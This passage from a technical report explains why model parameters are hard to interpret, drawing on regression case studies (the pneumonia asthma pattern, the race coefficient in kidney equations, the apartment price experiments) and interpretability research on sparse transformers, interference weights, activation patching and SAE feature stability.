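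The researchers invited 101 AI specialists at their own firm, the bank JPMorgan, to take a survey, and analysed the answers of 36. Each participant saw the coefficients of a small logistic model and of a straightened version of it, which replaces the S-shaped probability curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. In the straightened version, a coefficient of 1.61 becomes a rise of 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. Participants had to predict how the output of each model would change when one input changed.

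Participants did slightly better with the straightened model when they only had to give the direction of the change. When they had to choose its approximate size, their success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). For the logistic model, their most common answer was "don't know". The researchers had deliberately not said what kind of model it was, so participants had to rely on the coefficients and some worked examples. Someone who knew the formula and had a calculator could have answered every question.

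Straightening the curve also turns every risk below about 7% into zero. A straightened version of the invented pneumonia model would give a 70-year-old a risk of zero with or without asthma, which would hide the difference that a doctor ought to question.

### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Even a reader who understands a coefficient may not notice when it produces a bad prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered online experiments on this question, with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some could see its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, but both versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

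The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, as much as nearly doubling the floor area would have added.

In the first experiment, people who could see the two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model, though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate on ordinary apartments. The model overpriced the three-bathroom apartment, and people who could see the coefficients corrected that price less than people who could not. The second experiment used prices a tenth as high and had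 the same result.

This difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that a screen full of coefficients had been distracting people from the apartment itself. To test this, they warned half the participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who could see the coefficients again did worse than those who couldn't, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

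The participants were members of the public working with a single model, and an estate agent might have been suspicious of the three bathrooms. Readable parameters did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They found the fault because they were looking for one, whereas the participants saw the same coefficient while they were busy estimating prices.

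### Two coefficients in medicine

The pneumonia model with the asthma pattern came from an American project in the mid-1990s to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models the project tried. On one dataset, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the network gave the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

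Researchers found the asthma pattern using a less accurate program that learned if-then rules from the same records. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They thought the pattern was probably real and pointed out that, besides receiving aggressive treatment, people with asthma tend to seek help early when they have trouble breathing.

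The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, which the team could correct by changing one weight. They could have corrected the asthma pattern in the neural network too, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. But they decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the network had learned.

They were right to worry, though the readable models had not revealed everything either. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model, made mostly of one curve per input, to records of 14,199 patients from the project. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody in the original study had recognised either pattern. Both conditions were among the 46 recorded inputs, so the old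 logistic regression may well have had a readable weight for each.

The reader also needs to know both medicine and what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care would want the model to give asthma patients a lower risk, but a hospital deciding whom to admit would not.

A questionable coefficient was visible in the kidney equations for much longer. Doctors assess kidneys by their filtration rate, which is awkward to measure directly, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The first widely used equation, from 1999, included a coefficient for whether the patient was Black. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the justification that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Muscle produces creatinine, so on this reasoning the same creatinine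 level would indicate healthier kidneys in a Black patient. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*, the coefficient raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2% in the original equation and by 15.9% in its 2009 successor.

Suppose a hospital refers patients for a transplant assessment when their estimated rate falls to 20. It would refer a patient who isn't Black and has an estimate of 18. It would not refer a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result, because that patient's estimate would be 21.8 under the older equation or 20.9 under the newer one.

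Anyone could read this coefficient in the published equation. Specialists simplified the equation in 2000, adjusted its weights in 2006 and replaced it in 2009, and they kept race in it each time. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021), Delgado, who co-chaired a national task force on whether to remove race, dates the debate to as early as 2017 and names access to transplants as the biggest concern. *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021), by the National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology, credits medical students and junior doctors with leading the call for change.

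*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the societies' task force then took ten months to compare 26 ways of estimating kidney function. In September 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately switch to a new equation that does not include race, according to ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021).

Not everyone agrees that the coefficient was a fault. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. He also cites a projection that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR*, however,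 notes that body composition doesn't fully explain the difference in creatinine. So the coefficient may have improved the estimates on average even though the reason given for it was weak, and readers could not tell from its value whether doctors should use it.

The asthma rule and the race coefficient were about equally easy to read. But the asthma rule contradicted what doctors already believed, which gave them a reason to investigate. The race coefficient came with an explanation that many specialists accepted, and their expertise may have made it seem less suspicious. It became a problem that needed an answer only when people raised a different concern, about who was getting transplants.

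The power to change the model also mattered. The pneumonia team controlled a model that no hospital was using yet and could correct it with one edit. The kidney equations were in use across the country, and replacing them took two national societies and a formal review. Readability helped once the argument had started, because critics could point to the exact coefficient and calculate its effect on any patient.

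### Describing the weights of a network

A large network has too many weights for people to read one at a time, so researchers have started using language models to read them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tries this on small transformers whose training forces about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. This still leaves tens of thousands of weights to describe.

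To test a weight, the researchers set it to zero and run the network on a body of text to find where its predictions change most. They give those passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions of what the passages have in common, each as a short piece of code. One description is that the current token (a word or piece of a word) is "import" or "from", which are common in Python programs. The researchers keep the description with the highest score.

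The score depends on the network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Removing a weight usually raises the loss. The researchers then put the weight back only in the places that the description picks out, and calculate

recovery = (loss with weight removed − loss with weight partly restored) ÷ (loss with weight removed − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only in the described places lowers the loss to 2.3401, that recovers 90% of the increase. The researchers also restore the weight everywhere except those places. If this lowers the loss only to 2.3408, it recovers 20%, so 80% of the effect depends on the described places. The score is the lower of the two percentages, 80%.

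A description passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. The limit rules out descriptions that apply everywhere, which would recover the whole effect without explaining anything. A random description within the limit would score about 50% at most. The researchers then repeat the test on text that the language model never saw. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

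| Network | Original text | One new sample | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a headline figure of 12 to 31% for sparse models. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, which matches the results on one new sample. The most relevant figures for an audit are the 10 to 15% that held up reliably. In the ordinary networks, most of the apparent successes failed the stricter test.

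The descriptions that do pass can be informative. One neuron in the story model seemed, from its activations, to detect verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Its individual weights showed that it also responds negatively to verbs such as "thought" and "believed", which is not captured by the label "speech-verb detector".

A weight that fails may still have a simple role. One weight helps the code model avoid closing a quotation too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when the code could check only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also check the eight tokens before it. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by as much as 30 percentage points, although sparse networks always did better than ordinary ones. Better describers may therefore raise the figures. (Whether the circuits in sparse models are faithful, and how well descriptions score on random networks,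 are separate questions.)

### What an audit can do with partial descriptions

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have reliable descriptions, then 99.15% of the weights are explained. But this percentage is a poor measure of how much of the model an auditor understands, because everything the model does depends on the nonzero 1%.

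Suppose instead that a harmful behaviour depends on ten nonzero weights, and that each independently has a 15% chance of having a reliable description. The chance that at least one has a reliable description is about 80%, so the auditor may well find a clue. The chance that all ten do is about 1 in 170 million. An auditor could therefore use the descriptions to search for faults, but not to guarantee that there are none.

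Even a clue may be hard to recognise, because the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. An auditor might learn that a weight matters after the word "import" without learning whether it makes the model more likely to choose a safe software package or a malicious one. The description code also can't express most things that depend on meaning, such as whether a passage is about a person. Many harmful behaviours probably depend on meaning, so the weights behind them may be less likely than average to get a description. If a weight matters only after a rare phrase that isn't in the test text, it will seem to do nothing.

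The comparison with regression therefore holds, and the network is harder to audit. Language models can read every weight without the overload that may have affected the apartment experiments, but someone still has to recognise which descriptions indicate a fault. The pneumonia team could ask doctors who knew that asthma is dangerous, but no one has comparable knowledge of what a particular weight in a language model should do. The critics of the kidney equation also had a labelled coefficient to object to, whereas even in the sparse networks at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable label yet.

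## The size of a parameter and the size of its effect

In both regressions and neural networks, large parameters often don't have large effects. An auditor with too many parameters to read will probably start with the largest, which saves time only if those parameters have large effects.

### Magnitude, contribution and importance

The magnitude of a coefficient is its absolute value. The coefficient's contribution to a prediction is the coefficient times the value of the input in that case. "Importance" has several meanings, but an auditor usually wants to know how much removing the term would change the model's outputs over the cases that matter.

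The invented model of hospital stays predicts 3 days, plus 0.8 for each decade of age above 50, plus 1.5 for asthma. Asthma has the larger coefficient, but for a 90-year-old with asthma, age adds 3.2 days and asthma only 1.5. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and ages have a standard deviation of two decades. The age term then has a standard deviation of 1.6 days across patients, and the asthma term 0.45. Age therefore accounts for far more of the differences between predictions, although its coefficient is about half the size.

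If the hospital started recording age in years instead of decades, the coefficient on age would fall from 0.8 to 0.08. Every prediction would stay the same, but an auditor who ranked inputs by the size of their coefficients would think age hardly mattered.

Large coefficients can also cancel. Suppose a model predicts 10x − 10z, where x and z are readings from two thermometers in the same room that never differ by more than 0.01 degrees. The prediction then always stays within 0.1 of zero. At readings of 20.00 and 19.99, the two terms contribute 200 and −199.9, so the prediction is 0.1. Removing x alone would change the prediction by 200, while removing both terms would change it by 0.1. But the coefficients aren't harmless, because if one thermometer broke and read a degree too high, the prediction would change by 10.

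Medical researchers have the same difficulty with risk factors that tend to occur together. *Interpreting multiple logistic regression coefficients in prospective observational studies* (1984) warns that the magnitude of a coefficient is hard to assess when its input is correlated with others in the model. (Such coefficients can also change a lot from one sample to the next, which is a separate problem.)

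### Standardised coefficients

A common way to compare inputs with different units is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input and divide by the standard deviation of the outcome. The result, called a standardised coefficient, is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when the input increases by one standard deviation. It doesn't depend on whether the hospital records age in years or decades, but it does depend on how much age varies among the patients in the data.

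Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, objected to using these numbers as measures of effect. A made-up example shows the problem. In two cities, each extra gram of salt a day raises blood pressure by 2 points, and everything else that affects blood pressure adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Salt intake has a standard deviation of 1 gram in the first city and 4 grams in the second. The standardised coefficients are

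first city: 2 × 1 ÷ √(2² + 10²) ≈ 0.20

second city: 2 × 4 ÷ √(8² + 10²) ≈ 0.62

The standardised coefficient for salt is three times as large in the second city, although a gram of salt has the same effect in both. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* advises against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations.

How researchers choose their sample can have the same effect within one city. Baguley points out that psychologists calculate standardised effects from the spread in their sample, then interpret them as if they applied to the whole population. If a study recruited only people who eat either very little salt or a great deal, its standardised coefficient would be larger than the city's. Standardised coefficients are suited to describing how much of the variation in a particular group goes with each input, but they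 don't measure the effect of a person eating one gram less salt.

### Significance and size

Researchers also rank coefficients by statistical significance. They divide a coefficient by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and usually call the coefficient significant if the t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. If the true coefficient were zero, a t-statistic that far from zero would occur about 5% of the time.

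Suppose a regression of length of stay on a very large database gives a coefficient of 0.01 days for some feature of a hospital, with a standard error of 0.002. The t-statistic is 5, which is highly significant, but 0.01 days is only about 14 minutes. A small trial of a new drug might find that it shortens stays by 2 days, with a standard error of 1.5. The t-statistic is only about 1.3 in absolute value, yet the drug could matter much more than the hospital feature. Collecting four times as much data roughly halves a standard error, so any coefficient that isn't exactly zero becomes significant with enough data.

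McCloskey and Ziliak (1996), in *The Standard Error of Regressions*, argued that economists routinely confuse statistical significance with the size of an effect. They scored 182 papers that the *American Economic Review* published in the 1980s against 19 criteria, and reported that about three-quarters did poorly. Ziliak and McCloskey (2004), in *Size Matters*, reported that in 70% of these papers, economists did not distinguish statistical significance from importance for policy or science, and that in about 70% of those, they did not report how large the effects were. So about half of all the papers had both faults.

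They then scored 137 papers from the 1990s and found that the share with the main fault had risen to 82%. The share that remarked on a coefficient's sign but not its size rose from 53% to 81%. To show why size matters, they imagine two estimates of how demand for insulin responds to price. With an elasticity of −0.1, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by 0.1%, and with an elasticity of −4 it reduces them by 4%. Both estimates are negative and could be highly statistically significant, but they have very different consequences for patients.

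The headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Ziliak and McCloskey themselves found that 78% of the papers from the 1990s discussed the size of the coefficients somewhere. The 82% figure comes from a question about whether significance was "decisive, the conversation stopper", and the answer depends heavily on the scorer's judgment.

Hoover and Siegler, in *Sound and fury*, agree that statistical significance and importance are different but reject the claim that economists systematically confuse them. They found that the two surveys had left out about 20% of the eligible papers. When they asked which passages had led to each score, Ziliak told them no such records existed. They also reread some of the papers the surveys criticised most. One, on cigarette addiction, states in its introduction that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, without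 mentioning significance.

*Ziliak and McCloskey's Criticisms of Significance Tests* (Mayer 2012) reexamined 50 papers, 35 of them from Ziliak and McCloskey's surveys, and considered what a hurried reader would conclude from each. Mayer found no paper whose main message was clearly wrong because it confused statistical significance with the size of an effect, and two whose main message arguably was. His standard was lenient, since a paper could pass by printing the coefficient in a table without discussing its size. He also reports that Patrick O'Brien had earlier studied 118 economic history papers and found that 23 used significance tests inappropriately, which affected the main conclusion in eight.

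The right figure is probably between 82% and Mayer's near zero, depending on how much help a reader should get. A coefficient in a table is readable, but readers still have to judge for themselves whether it is large.

Statistical significance is still useful, because a large coefficient may just be noise. Sometimes whether an effect exists also matters more than how large it is. Mayer gives the example of a firm whose hiring depends much more on education than on race. A significant coefficient on race would still support a claim of discrimination.

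### An odds ratio that changes without confounding

Even the size of a correctly estimated effect can depend on what else is in the model. Suppose researchers run a trial with two equally large groups of patients and randomly assign half of each group to a treatment. The odds ratio is the treated patients' odds of recovery, p / (1 − p), where p is their probability of recovery, divided by the untreated patients' odds.

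| | Recover with treatment | Recover without it | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 50% | 9 | 40 points |
| Group B | 50% | 10% | 9 | 40 points |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% | 5.4 | 40 points |

In group A, the odds of recovery are 9 with treatment and 1 without it. In group B, they are 1 and 1/9. Both groups have an odds ratio of 9, but the odds ratio for everyone together is (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 5.4. It is lower only because the odds ratio for a whole population is generally not an average of the odds ratios within it, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. Random assignment rules out a confounder, meaning a common cause of treatment and recovery, and each group makes up half of both the treated and the untreated patients. The difference in risk does not have this problem, and is 40 percentage points in each group and overall.

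In a logistic regression, the coefficient on treatment is the logarithm of the odds ratio. It would be 2.20 if the model included the patient's group and 1.69 if it didn't. Both are correct, but the larger coefficient compares patients within the same group, while the smaller compares the whole population with and without treatment. A doctor who applied the within-group odds ratio of 9 to the overall recovery rate of 30% would expect 79% of patients to recover with treatment, when the correct figure is 70%.

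*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a more extreme example. In its model, treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10, but another variable, unrelated to treatment, has such a strong effect that most patients' probabilities are already close to 0% or 100%. Multiplying the odds by 10 barely changes those probabilities. Over the whole population, treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 50% to about 62%, an odds ratio of only about 1.6.

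In practice the discrepancy is often small. In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) describes a hypothetical study of 40,000 people in which 22.5% develop a disease. The odds ratio is 2.43 before adjusting for sex and 2.50 after, and the gap is even smaller for rare diseases. But Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) warn that adjusting for a very strong risk factor can change an odds ratio dramatically even when the factor isn't a confounder. This can mislead researchers who test for confounding by adding a variable and checking whether the coefficient of interest changes.

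### Weights without units

In a regression, someone at least chose the units and can tell the reader what they are. The activations inside a neural network have no natural units. In a ReLU network, anyone can change their scale without affecting the output, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant:

ReLU(cu) = c · ReLU(u), for any c above 0

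If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant are multiplied by a positive number c, and its outgoing weights are divided by c, the network computes the same function as before. For example, with c = 100, 3 · ReLU(2x + 1) becomes 0.03 · ReLU(200x + 100). Both versions give 9 at x = 1, and both give 0 when 2x + 1 is negative. But the largest weight is 3 in the first version and 200 in the second.

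Each ReLU neuron can have its own c, so nobody can tell from the raw weights alone which neurons matter. The Alignment Research Center used this freedom to simplify its ten-parameter network before analysing it. Multiplying a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together cancels c, since 2 × 3 and 200 × 0.03 are both 6. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they calculate virtual weights, which are products of weight matrices that give the direct linear effect of one component on another.

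### Interference weights in a small language model

A large virtual weight can still be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. It has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons processes the result. The heads and neurons all read from and add to the residual stream, a shared list of 256 numbers. The network then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

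Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. They then calculated all of the virtual weights between features, tokens, text positions and logits, about 331 million in total. This is more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original network. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the network's output exactly.

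Many of these connections exist only because the network has to fit thousands of tokens and features into 256 numbers. A smaller example is a network that has to pass three signals through two numbers. The best it can do is give the signals directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If it reads the signals back along the same directions, each one registers as a useful 1 in its own place and, as a by-product, −0.5 in the other two. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

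To find such weights, they measured two things. A weight's *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that acts directly on one logit, it is

½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is how active the source is (1 or 0 for a token) and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the outputs with and without the weight. The unit is the nat, which researchers also use for a model's loss.

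For example, suppose the source token makes up one in a thousand tokens. A weight of 2 towards a next token with a probability of 25% has an effectiveness of 0.000375 nats. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000000008 nats. The second weight is twice as large, but its effectiveness is about 47,000 times smaller.

A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss from removing it. In the example, removing the weight of 2 lowers the probability of the target token from 25% to 4.3%. This raises the loss by 1.76 nats when the target is the right answer and lowers it by 0.24 nats when it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful only if the target is right more than about 12% of the time, and we can't tell from the weight alone whether it is.

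The clearest case of interference comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It usually changes very little because other parts of the network push "utions" down, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of magnitude, "utions" dropped out of the top few, and "T" came first and "E" second.

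Large weights are sometimes useful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which favour the East Asian full stop and the pieces of code that begin Chinese characters, are very helpful. The largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages favour Arabic script, and they are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. Turner and colleagues therefore advise caution about large virtual weights without dismissing them.

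The network also contains an example similar to 10x − 10z. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on where a token appears. Information about position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs largely cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average (r² = 0.912). Their sum is roughly constant, and its largest value is only about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

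The feature depends on attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public". Other kinds of blank space attract similar attention, but strong negative weights stop the feature from responding to them. The line break itself has a weak positive weight that is easy to miss in a list sorted by magnitude.

Across the whole network, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1% of its value. Removing the least effective 85% raises the loss by about 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raises the loss far more.

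This is a large reduction, but it still leaves about 99 million weights after the first cut and 50 million after the second, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original network. As in the tests on sparse networks, a weight that matters only on text missing from the sample (the sample here is about 537 million tokens) would seem to do nothing.

They also had to separate statistical significance from effect size, as economists do. Each helpfulness estimate used a billion tokens of data, so even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. They therefore counted how many weights had effects above various minimum sizes. One threshold is based on the 4.94-nat difference between the model's loss and the loss from random guessing. Divided equally among all the virtual weights, that difference is about 0.000000015 nats per weight.

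A parameter's magnitude is a poor guide to its importance in neural networks, as it is in regression, so the analogy is close. But comparing the two terms in the hospital regression took only the spread of ages and the share of patients with asthma, while measuring importance in a one-layer network took hundreds of millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues say their measurements do not scale well to the largest models.

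### Logits and probabilities

Researchers can also measure effects by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, often from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt with a different answer. They still have to choose a scale, such as the change in the probability of the clean answer or the logit difference, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the other answer.

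If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of −3 means that the clean answer has a probability of 4.7%. Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit difference, and a researcher restores them one after another. The probability rises to 26.9%, then 73.1%, then 95.3%. The components contribute equally on the logit scale, but on the probability scale the second seems about twice as important as either of the others. Whichever component is restored second will seem the most important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

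Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If a component subtracts 2 from a logit difference of −3, the probability falls from 4.7% to 0.7%, a drop of only 4 points, whereas adding 2 would raise it by 22 points. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this problem in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads that push the model away from the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced names to make the corrupted prompts, the logit difference revealed both heads, but probability revealed only one. They recommend the logit difference for this reason, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes its use as standard practice.

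A component can also help by lowering the logits of the wrong answers, which looking only at the right answer's logit would miss. For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore compares the change in the right answer's logit with the average change across all four options.

The choice of scale doesn't always matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit differences for some tasks and probability differences for others, and reports that using KL divergence did not qualitatively change the conclusions.

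The better scale for an auditor depends on the question. Logit differences are more useful for finding which components push the model towards an answer, because a change of a given size counts the same whatever the starting probability. An auditor who wants to know how often a model will give dangerous instructions needs probabilities, and so also has to know the starting risk, as with the asthma coefficient.

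## Different parameters that fit equally well

So far, this report has taken the coefficients, weights and features as given and discussed the difficulty of interpreting them. But a fitting procedure could often have produced very different numbers that match the data just as well. An auditor who interprets one set of numbers therefore needs a reason to prefer it to the others.

### Two columns for the same age

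Suppose the hospital's database records each patient's age twice, once from the admission form and once from the insurer, and the two columns always agree. Someone fits the model of hospital stays with both:

ŷ = 3 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two records of age, in decades above 50. Since they are always equal, the prediction is 3 + (b₁ + b₂)x₁, and the data determine only the sum of the coefficients. If the sum is 0.8, setting (b₁, b₂) to (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) or (10.8, −10) gives the same prediction for every patient in the database.

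Statisticians call b₁ unidentified. A quantity is unidentified if the assumptions allow two sets of parameter values that imply exactly the same distribution of data but give that quantity different values. The sum b₁ + b₂ is identified, because every pair that fits adds up to 0.8.

Sampling error is a different problem. It is the gap between an estimate and the true value that arises because the data are only a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Data from a million more patients would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but would not help to divide it between the two columns. Software still reports coefficients in this case. Some programs drop one column and others split the effect evenly, so an auditor who sees 0.4 for both columns may be seeing the result of a software convention.

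Real columns are more often nearly identical than identical. The usual measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² here is the share of the variation in one input that the other inputs account for. Correlation with the other inputs multiplies the variance of that input's estimated coefficient by this factor. With R² = 0.99, the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 10 times larger, and the hospital would need 100 times as many patients to get the same precision as with uncorrelated inputs.

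Suppose each coefficient would have a standard error of 0.05 without the overlap. With two inputs and an R² of 0.99 between them, each standard error rises to 0.5. An estimate of 0.4 then has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.4, so even its sign is uncertain. But the standard error of the coefficients' sum is still about 0.05. This is technically sampling error, since enough data would eventually separate the coefficients, but with the data the hospital has, the result is much the same as non-identification.

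In 1973, Gary McDonald and Richard Schwing showed how this affects research on air pollution. They regressed death rates in 60 American metropolitan areas on 15 measures of weather, population and pollution. Two of the pollutants, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, were almost perfectly correlated across the areas. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, gave nitrogen oxides a positive coefficient and hydrocarbons a negative one, which would mean that hydrocarbon pollution lowered death rates.

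McDonald and Schwing then tried ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients, and some of the coefficients changed considerably. The penalty makes the estimates more stable by selecting smaller coefficients from among those that fit about equally well, but it adds no information about which pollutant kills people.

### Many good models

Models can also fit about equally well while using different inputs. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman imagined choosing the best five inputs from a list of 30 for a linear regression. There are 142,506 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest. The inputs that appear to matter would differ from model to model.

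Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), study all the good models together. They start with a reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a chosen class that satisfies

average loss of f ≤ average loss of the reference model + ε

where the loss measures prediction error, the average is over the whole population, and ε is the amount of extra error that the analyst will tolerate. As *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out, the set also depends on the dataset and on which measure of loss the analyst uses.

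We can then measure how much each good model relies on an input by replacing that input with values drawn at random from other people and dividing the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be identical copies of an input with a variance of 1, and let the outcome be that input plus noise with a variance of 1. A model that predicts cx₁ + (1 − c)x₂ has a squared error of 1 whatever c is, and its reliance on x₁ is 1 + 2c². If c can be anything from 0 to 1, reliance on x₁ runs from 1 to 3, so some of these equally good models don't use x₁, while others rely on it heavily.

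Researchers call this range model class reliance. Unlike a single model, it can show whether every good model in the class relies on an input. They all do if the lower limit is well above 1, and none does if the upper limit is close to 1. But the range is only practical to calculate for some kinds of model. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that Rashomon sets are computationally hard to find for anything but simple classes.

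The choice of fitting method can have a similar effect. In 2021, Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues, including Caruana, compared several ways of fitting additive models, the readable kind with one curve per input. Methods with about the same accuracy could produce different, even contradictory, curves from the same data. Methods that used only a few inputs sometimes missed patterns affecting small groups of people. In cases like the pneumonia model, a doctor can question a suspicious curve only if the fitting method happened to produce it.

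As Rudin points out, a lender can probably find a simple model among the many good ones, and this is still a good reason to choose a readable model. But the more good models there are, the less the lender can learn about borrowers from the coefficients of the one it chose, because another readable model might have led it to different conclusions.

### Features that depend on the random seed

When researchers train an SAE on a network's activations, they are fitting a second model, and they can get a different dictionary of features each time. The explanation is therefore uncertain even though the network's owner already has its weights and knows which network to explain.

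An SAE begins with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and training adjusts them to reduce the error. With least squares, any starting point leads to the same lowest error, but training an SAE can end at many different sets of weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much difference the seed makes. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order.

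The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them to make the paired features as similar as possible on average. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction for detecting its concept and another for writing it back into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by either direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) in both cases.

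By this fairly generous standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. As more SAEs were trained, the share of features found in only one of them fell slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

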